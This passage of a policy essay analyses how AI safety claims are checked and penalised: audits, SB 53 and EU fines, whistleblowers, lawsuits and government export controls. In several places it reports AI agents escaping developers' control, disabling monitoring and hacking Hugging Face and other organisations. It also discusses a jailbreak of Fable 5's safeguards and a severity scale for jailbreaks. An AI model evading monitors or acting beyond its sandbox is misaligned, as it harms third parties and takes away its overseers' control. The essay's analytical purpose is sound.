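A yearly audit is also too slow for many safety claims. The British AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in the same month that Anthropic restricted it, when the results could still affect the debate. An annual audit might have come after Anthropic had released the public version. Lawmakers could require an extra audit whenever a developer restricts a finished model or substantially weakens its safety framework.

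### Why audits seldom reveal motives

An auditor can check a test result by repeating the test, but nobody can repeat the company's decision to see what it would have done with a different result. Even if an audit confirmed that Mythos Preview was dangerous, it could not show whether a shortage of computing power would have led Anthropic to restrict a harmless model too.

Auditors can rule out some explanations for a restriction. A second-level auditor could search decision records and interview staff from several departments for signs that executives chose the restriction before the tests began. But executives who know that an auditor will read the minutes can discuss any commercial reasons elsewhere. The back-checks in Gujarat worked because a second team could take its own reading from the chimney, whereas an executive who gives one auditor a false reason can repeat it to the next.

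An auditor can learn more from a longer record, especially from decisions in which safety and profit conflicted. Suppose a sincere company follows the safety evidence in 90% of such conflicts and an insincere one in 30%. Each time a company does so in a conflict, the odds that it is sincere triple. An auditor who starts out 50% confident that it is sincere should be 75% confident after one such decision and nearly 99% confident after four. Decisions in which safety and profit agreed don't change the odds, because both kinds of company would have made them. This calculation assumes that every conflict is equally costly, but a company that knew an auditor was keeping count could give up a little money on several small decisions to earn trust before one worth billions.

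## Detecting and penalizing false disclosure

A company that misleads an auditor, a regulator or the public has little to fear unless someone finds out and the company then loses more than it gained. Audits can expose a false statement, but so can employees, outside researchers, competitors and customers. How much the company then loses depends largely on the law.

### When concealment pays

Let G be what a company gains by concealing a fact instead of disclosing it, q the chance that someone detects the concealment, F the fine, and L the other losses that follow detection, such as lost customers and lawsuits. Concealment pays when

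G > q × (F + L).

Suppose a developer with annual turnover of $20 billion hides a bad test result to avoid a launch delay that would cost it $50 million, and the chance of detection is 10%. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the expected fine is at most $100,000. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of turnover, which is $600 million for this company, so the expected fine could be as high as $60 million. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million late in the process, but even the higher maximum would not have deterred this company, because the expected fine would have been at most $1 million.

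| Rule | Maximum fine for one violation | Expected fine if q is 10% | Value of q at which the fine alone cancels the $50 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 | None, since certain detection costs only $1 million |
| SB 53 before the late amendments | $10 million | $1 million | None, since certain detection costs only $10 million |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $60 million | 8.3% |

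These are maximum fines. If the European Commission imposed a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine would fall to $6 million and concealment would be profitable in Europe too. At a 10% chance of detection, California would have to prove 500 separate violations for the fines to cancel the gain.

Most of the deterrence in California therefore has to come from losses other than fines. Those losses would have to reach $499 million to deter a developer facing a single $1 million fine. A company about to sell shares might lose that much if investors stopped trusting it. But customers may stay with a developer that hid a small chance of catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

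An executive who conceals information may gain personally from a successful launch while the shareholders pay the fine. Personal liability can deter that executive even when the company could easily afford the penalty. When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, among other claims, it named Sam Altman as a defendant alongside five OpenAI entities, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

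### Employees

If five people know about a hidden test result and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With 20 people it is 33%, and with 100 it is 87%. An increase from 10% to 33% would raise the expected European fine in the example from $60 million to about $200 million, but the expected Californian fine would rise to only $330,000.

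SB 53 addresses part of the complaint AI company staff made in their 2024 open letter. A developer may not use a contract or company rule to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company, and may not retaliate against one who does. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the law or that its activities, even if legal, pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

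An employee who sues over retaliation need only show that their report probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates on what they have done about it, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from anyone accused in it.

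The main criticism of California's whistleblower protections is that too few people qualify for them. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A covered employee must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and lawmakers removed contractors from coverage. Contractors can know whether a company's published figures are honest; for example, they checked the first sample of Mythos Preview's reports on software flaws.

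SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place, so other employees can use that law to report violations of SB 53. An engineer outside the safety team therefore has some protection for reporting that the company lied about a catastrophic risk, but much less for reporting a lawful plan that they think is dangerous.

The narrow definition makes it especially hard to expose a pretext. If Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because it was short of computing power, the people most likely to know would have been those who plan data centers and product launches, few of whom assess catastrophic risks as part of their jobs.

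SB 53's protection also doesn't extend to an employee who talks to a journalist. The 2024 letter asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels failed. A report to the attorney general is exempt from the public records law, and the yearly summaries of these reports, which begin in January 2027, will leave out names. An employee can start an investigation, but the public may go on believing a false claim until the state acts.

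### Outside researchers

Researchers who test a model for dangerous behavior often have to break its terms of use, for instance by asking for help with an attack or getting around a filter. The company can close their accounts or sue them, and they may be prosecuted under laws against unauthorized computer access. A legal safe harbor removes these threats for researchers who follow set rules, such as reporting a problem to the developer before publishing it and not touching other people's data.

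The United States has part of this protection. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main hacking law for good-faith security research. But a company can still sue, and the policy may not help someone who tests whether a chatbot gives advice on pathogens, because that isn't security research in the usual sense. SB 53 has no safe harbor for outsiders. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office must review only reports from developers.

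A company can promise not to sue researchers, but it can also withdraw the promise or decide that a critic doesn't count as a researcher. A law would be more dependable, though it would have to distinguish researchers from criminals who claim to be doing research. An independent body could register researchers before they begin and hear appeals from those whose accounts a company closes.

A safe harbor would be most useful for checking claims that a product on sale is safe. Outsiders could try to break Fable 5's cyber safeguards, which Anthropic claims are extremely difficult to break, instead of relying on the company's account of who had tried. A safe harbor would do little to help check a claim that a withheld model is dangerous, because researchers couldn't use the model to test it.

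### Competitors and customers

Competitors have staff who know where AI systems fail, the computing power to repeat a test, and sales to win if they find a mistake. They also check one another, as the security companies Aisle and Semgrep did after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Customers and bystanders see how a system behaves outside tests. In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that AI agents were attacking it. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, the company says it learned that it had lost control of its own agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. A developer with poor monitoring can make a false assurance without knowing it, and even an honest employee may then have nothing to report.

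A competitor can also gain from a false accusation. Suppose it would accuse a developer with probability 0.9 if the developer's statement were false and 0.6 if it were true. The accusation multiplies the odds that the statement is false by 1.5, so a listener who thought this 10% likely should now think it about 14% likely. Competitors may keep quiet about a weakness they share, and customers who have built a product on a model may not want their own customers to hear about its faults. Amazon, which reported on Fable 5, has invested in Anthropic but also builds competing models, so it has reasons both to protect Anthropic and to criticize it.

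A regulator can treat such accusations as leads. It can ask the accuser to disclose its method, data and financial interests, and then have someone else repeat the test. The regulator matters in California because only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's fines, so a competitor or customer can't bring that case even with perfect proof.

### What SB 53's ban on false statements covers

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, whether they exaggerate or understate it, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) does not limit the ban to required documents, so it should also apply to interviews and advertisements.

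The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material", so a developer accused of exaggerating could argue that the danger was imaginary and its statement therefore wasn't about a catastrophic risk. A court would probably reject this argument, since it would give the wildest exaggerations the most protection. The other limits in the definition are harder to overcome. For example, a false warning about many small thefts may be outside the ban, because the law counts only harm from a single incident.

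The ban covers only half of a leadership claim. A developer can violate it by falsely describing its own precautions against catastrophe, but not by falsely calling its rivals reckless, because that statement is about other developers' models.

A pretext is harder still, because everything a company says about the danger can be true. Suppose a developer announces that it restricted a model because of a catastrophic risk. The risk is real, but the developer restricted the model because it lacked the computing power to serve more users. The attorney general could argue that the announcement was a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. That seems a fair reading of the words, but the state would need proof of the company's real reason.

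The law exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Lawmakers added this exemption in the same late amendments that cut the fine. It is sensible for forecasts, because a company shouldn't face a penalty for an honest and careful guess that turns out to be wrong, as when OpenAI overestimated the dangers of GPT-2 in 2019.

Because a statement must be both sincere and reasonable to qualify, the state can win without proving an intent to deceive if it shows that no sensible company with the same test results would have made the statement. But when experts disagree, many different statements are reasonable. If one internal team puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 20%, the company can defend either figure. To show that it chose the figure that suited its business, the attorney general would need messages or testimony about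 what the executives believed. Vague claims are even safer for a company, since it is hard to prove that a risk wasn't "very low" or that a safeguard wasn't "robust".

A reader of the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The good-faith exemption weakens this objection, as do the reports that large developers must publish anyway. But a cautious lawyer may still advise an executive against giving voluntary warnings. Publishing the evidence and doubts behind a warning can reduce a company's legal risk and give outsiders the information they need.

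A smaller frontier developer also breaks the law if it makes the same false statement, but SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. The state might still be able to use its general law on unfair business practices against the smaller developer, since that law also covers unlawful practices.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from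 deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. SB 53 makes a developer's framework binding, so releasing the model without them could violate the law.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said it had found no such autonomy in the model, based on its tests and the judgment of its internal experts. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

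Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the new model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". That description is compatible with OpenAI's defense if long-range autonomy means something more demanding. But OpenAI defined the term, chose the tests, and had its own staff judge the results.

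If OpenAI's clarification materially changed the framework, SB 53 required the company to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it only explained the existing text, a court would have to decide what the original text meant. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the accusation does not appear to have led to any public finding.

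The episode still shows one benefit of requiring companies to publish their frameworks. A small group with no inside access could compare OpenAI's promise with its release documents and make a specific accusation within days. But the promise was OpenAI's own choice. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53's demands as very low: companies must adopt a safety plan of their choice, be honest about it and change it when they need to.

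### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face was far more serious, but SB 53 did not cover it. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, although it had opposed California's attempt at an AI safety law in 2024.

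California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. Cheng (2026) reports in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta also said his team was looking very closely at Anthropic. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16.

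The lawsuit makes two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, which is conduct that harms or endangers a community. The unfair competition claim depends partly on allegedly false assurances. The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped while telling the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

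OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The office says the company wouldn't give full details and answered the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) includes an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

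California is seeking $2,500 for each violation it proves from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 violations, the two would owe a total of $400,000. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, they would owe $5 billion. The total could therefore depend much more on how the court counts violations than on the amount of each penalty.

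The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but that alone would not deter concealment. A company with a 10% chance of being caught would keep its gain nine times out of ten, so in the earlier example fines and other losses would still have to reach $450 million.

Much of the state's case comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. The complaint cites the company's admission about the 80 incidents and its October report that internal agents had disabled monitoring. If admitting a problem leads to a lawsuit, the next company has more reason to hide one. Suppose an incident costs a company $100 million once it becomes public, and a hidden incident has a 10% chance of coming out. The extra fine for hiding it would have to exceed $900 million to make reporting cheaper. If the state halved the liability of companies that reported promptly, an extra fine of just over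 $400 million would be enough. The discount shouldn't be so large that companies stop trying to prevent incidents.

A lawsuit can also uncover evidence that an audit might miss. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal messages and question executives under oath, and an executive who lies risks personal punishment. A lawsuit is therefore one of the few ways outsiders might learn why a company made a decision. But lawsuits take a long time, and the decision may no longer matter by the time the evidence comes out.

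None of these actions tests whether the law can punish someone for exaggerating a danger. The Midas Project and Bonta both accuse OpenAI of doing too little about a risk. At least eight other states have sued the company over harm to its chatbot's users.

### The European inquiries

European officials are examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that a test partner's configuration error gave Anthropic's Claude real internet access during hacking tests, and that the model then broke into three organizations' systems. The European Commission sent each company two requests for information and received their replies on November 24. It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European companies and how the developers had changed their risk assessments.

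Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month but might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission had not fined Anthropic or OpenAI.

The companies may argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model gets out and affects the European market. If courts reject the official's reading, the large European fines won't apply to such incidents. This uncertainty weakens deterrence even before a court rules. If the developer in the earlier example thinks there is an even chance that the act covers its conduct, the expected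 fine falls from $60 million to $30 million, and concealing a $50 million problem becomes profitable again.

The inquiries mainly concern how the companies assessed and controlled risk, but they also expose the companies to a direct penalty for false disclosure. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to the same 3% of turnover for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. A developer that exaggerates a danger in an interview doesn't face that penalty. But if the Commission formally asks for the evidence, the developer has to back up the warning, admit that it can't, or risk a fine hundreds of times larger than California's.

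## Safety claims made by governments

Nobody can fine a government for making a false safety claim. Governments may exaggerate a danger to help domestic companies, weaken a rival country, punish a critic or avoid blame for an attack, and they can classify the evidence. The main checks on them are courts and legislatures, which can demand an official's reasons. Courts can sometimes overturn a decision that lacks good reasons.

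### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, it also gave a few approved organizations Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for defending software. The US government knew about the launch in advance. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had notified officials several times and that they had not objected. Demir (2026) relays the stronger claim that Anthropic had completed testing with the government and received its approval. Both accounts seem to come from Anthropic's side.

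The warning came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

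At 1 p.m. on June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It cited a national security threat but, according to the company's side, did not describe it. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get an export license before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality on short notice, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the license requirement the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

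Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. In it, Lutnick cited a regulation on exports for military-intelligence use in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible, and that the order applied to foreigners from every country.

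Amazon's finding alone does not easily explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. A way past Fable 5's safeguards makes Fable 5 more dangerous, but makes little difference to Mythos 5, a version that already had fewer safeguards and went only to approved users. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, describe another possible concern. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organizations that would get access to Mythos, then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. (SK Telecom, which some reports named, said there was no basis for the suspicion.) The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If this concern was the main reason for the order, Amazon's finding gave officials an occasion to issue it, and much of the public argument about the bypass did not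 address the main reason.

### The officials' case and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest official account. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that, according to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls. He denied any connection to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Another official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why the order named only one company's models.

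A government may have good reason to act first and explain later. If attackers are already using a bypass, delay helps them, and so would a public description of it. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had used this bypass. But it was unclear what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, which is an argument about marginal risk. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that many less capable models found the same software flaws as Fable 5. Fable 5 had also demonstrated how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's own smaller models. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and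 had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents.

The comparison is strong evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report, because anyone with the report can repeat it. It is weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have unlocked, because the same technique might have worked on harder tasks that Amazon did not try and that only Fable 5 could perform. Officials who feared this could have asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to test for it.

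Amazon competes with Anthropic, but it also owns a stake in the company and would lose money in a shutdown, which makes the warning more credible. However, Jassy may have thought the problem would be fixed quietly, in which case he would have expected the warning to cost Amazon little.

### Evidence that could have settled the dispute

Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). Among other things, they requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other public models had the same abilities and when officials had first raised their concern with Anthropic. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session if necessary. Most of the dispute concerned five factual questions.

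| Disputed question | Evidence that could answer it | What the public got |
|---|---|---|
| Did the bypass unlock anything that other models couldn't do? | The same tests on other models, plus harder tests on Fable 5 | Anthropic's comparison on June 30 |
| Had a group linked to China used it? | Anthropic's usage logs and the government's intelligence | A report from unnamed sources |
| Did Anthropic refuse to fix it? | A dated record of the calls on June 12 | Conflicting accounts |
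| Had the government assessed the risk before it acted? | A dated assessment | An official's later testimony |
| Did officials hold other companies to the same standard? | Results for competing models | An official's unsupported statement |

Only the question about China clearly needed secrecy. Officials could have given Anthropic the evidence in confidence on June 12, and CAISI could have repeated Amazon's tests on competing models within days.

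Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was CAISI's job. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order because the law did not require it. A CAISI assessment dated before the afternoon of June 12 would support his account, but if the first assessment came later, something else must have driven the decision.

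Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that Commerce could end speculation about its motives by publishing guidance on the threat, the steps that would remove it and whether other models were vulnerable. Such guidance would help a great deal in assessing the danger but less in assessing the motive, since an agency can write a sound technical case for a decision it has already made for other reasons.

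### How the controls ended

On June 26 Commerce let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because the old safeguards were the ones in place on June 12. But even very strong safeguards can be inadequate for a sufficiently dangerous model.

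In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on rules for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

A private settlement also silences the developer, which is best placed to test the government's claim. Anthropic had recently filed for its stock-market listing, and Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the listing. A company in that position has good reason to settle even if it thinks there was no danger.

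Informal requests leave outsiders even less to examine. At the end of June, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). There was no order for a customer to challenge or a court to review. President Trump's June 2 executive order describes early government access to new models as voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. A duty to give reasons should therefore extend to requests that a company can't comfortably refuse. At a minimum, the agency could record what it asked for, when and why.

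### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic attributed part of the trouble to the lack of an agreed way to describe the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. It began developing a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early draft once Fable 5 was back online. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each several times more serious than the last. Scorers rate a jailbreak on four factors and add up the results.

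| Factor | What it measures | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Other public tools or models can do the same |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it works for | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn it into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts |
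| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | A trusted researcher has kept it confidential |

If a jailbreak adds no capability, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0. Anthropic's own test results suggest that Amazon's finding should get this rating. An official who disagreed would have to name something the bypass made possible that other models could not do, and two laboratories could then test that claim. This is better than arguing about whether a jailbreak is "narrow" or "dangerous".

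The score depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. But if five developers release equally dangerous models in the same month, each can say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing to what the other four can already do. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by not letting developers discount information that people can get only from other AI models.

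Adding up the factors can also hide important differences. Suppose each is worth up to 4 points. A jailbreak that scores 4 for the help it gives experts and 0 on the other three factors has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four. The first could be far worse if a foreign intelligence agency learned of it. Scorers may raise the final level above the calculated one in such cases, but may not lower it. This stops a developer from playing down an embarrassing result, but a government or a competitor could still exaggerate one. Requiring written reasons and evidence for every increase would help prevent that.

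The scale also leaves open the most political decision, which is when governments should restrict access to a model. Anthropic has promised to immediately start deploying defenses against the most severe jailbreaks, but no government has agreed to restrict models only for jailbreaks above a certain level. The scale grades jailbreak techniques, not customers, so it could not have settled whether a Korean company should have had access to Mythos.

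### What makes a government give reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires American agencies to explain their decisions. An agency compiles an administrative record of the material it considered, and people harmed by the decision can sue. A judge checks whether the agency considered the important aspects of the problem and whether its explanation fits the evidence. The judge can cancel a decision that fails this test, but cannot cancel one merely because it is unwise.

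The Supreme Court applied this rule to a pretext in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, wanted the 2020 census to ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question well before that department requested it, and that his staff had looked for an agency to make the request. The Court accepted that a secretary could lawfully choose to ask about citizenship, but it refused to let the decision stand on a contrived reason. The administration soon dropped the question.

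The Court therefore judged the soundness of a decision separately from the honesty of its stated reason. Companies face no equivalent rule. Even if someone proved that Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because the company was short of computing power, no court would cancel the restriction on that ground. The rule is also limited for governments, because it allows officials to have unstated motives alongside a genuine stated one, and an agency that loses can try again with a better explanation.

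The rule also hardly touches export controls, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's main provisions on judicial review. The law therefore gave Lutnick less reason to explain cutting off a model than Ross had to explain the census question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. That argument has some force because, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out, the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. But Commerce lifted the controls a week after the suit, which left little time for a ruling. A ruling on authority would also have settled only whether the government may restrict such a model,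 without testing whether the model was dangerous.

A judge can review a government decision even when the evidence for it is classified. In some national security cases, judges read secret documents in private without showing them to the other side. The federal appeals court in Washington has used this procedure for groups that the government designates as foreign terrorist organizations. It has also required officials to give such groups advance notice unless the officials can show that notice would harm security. A judge could have examined the suspicion about a Chinese group's use of Fable 5 in the same way. However, a judge who uses this procedure hears only one side and may not know enough about AI to notice what is missing. A court-appointed technical expert with a security clearance could reduce that problem.

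### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In late 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly confirmed on February 26, 2026 that the company would not drop those bans. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

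In this case, the government claimed that a company was dangerous. Unlike the June order, this claim produced an administrative record, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo that Emil Michael, a senior official, wrote on March 2, one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome.

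The government then changed its reasons. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access its models once the military has installed them. In a second declaration a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from updates. The government eventually conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's. It then argued only that it no longer trusted Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press.

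Officials had also not acted as if they feared sabotage. A few days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its models, a step that would have treated the company as essential to national security. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be pretexts and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it.

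The email is the most revealing evidence, but only when read with the government's later argument in court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Continuing to negotiate proves little by itself, because a buyer can sensibly distrust a supplier until the supplier accepts better terms. But if Michael had already believed the court argument in March, he would have expected a new contract to give the military no protection.

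The law also required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. He asserted that none was available but didn't tell Congress which he had considered. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help with that. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, supplied it instead.

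In this case, a duty to give reasons exposed a motive, which audits of companies seldom do. But the motive was unusually easy to find, because Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's politics and "arrogance" on social media before anyone wrote the memo. More careful officials would have written the memo first, kept their anger out of it and stopped negotiating, which would have left Lin with much less evidence.

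### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had made a second designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that companies challenge decisions under that act directly in the federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25, a month after Lin's ruling, that court upheld the second designation two to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority reasoned that Hegseth had stayed within his authority because balancing the risks of new technology was his responsibility.

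The wording of the two laws is part of the explanation. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found that a supplier does not become one by openly refusing a contract term. The 2018 act refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", which is easier to satisfy. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government had told the appeals court that the designations were distinct actions and that Lin's ruling did not help Anthropic. But the wording can't explain everything, since Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the 2018 act's definition.

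The two courts also reviewed different sets of decisions. Lin considered the first designation alongside Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on business with contractors, which the government admitted had no basis in the statute. Alongside those decisions, the designation looked like part of a punishment. The Washington court considered only the second designation.

The remaining difference is how far judges will trust officials on military matters. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military technology during a war. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer said the Pentagon had skipped milder measures because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Lin also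 accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found no evidence of urgency and no specific reason to suspect sabotage.

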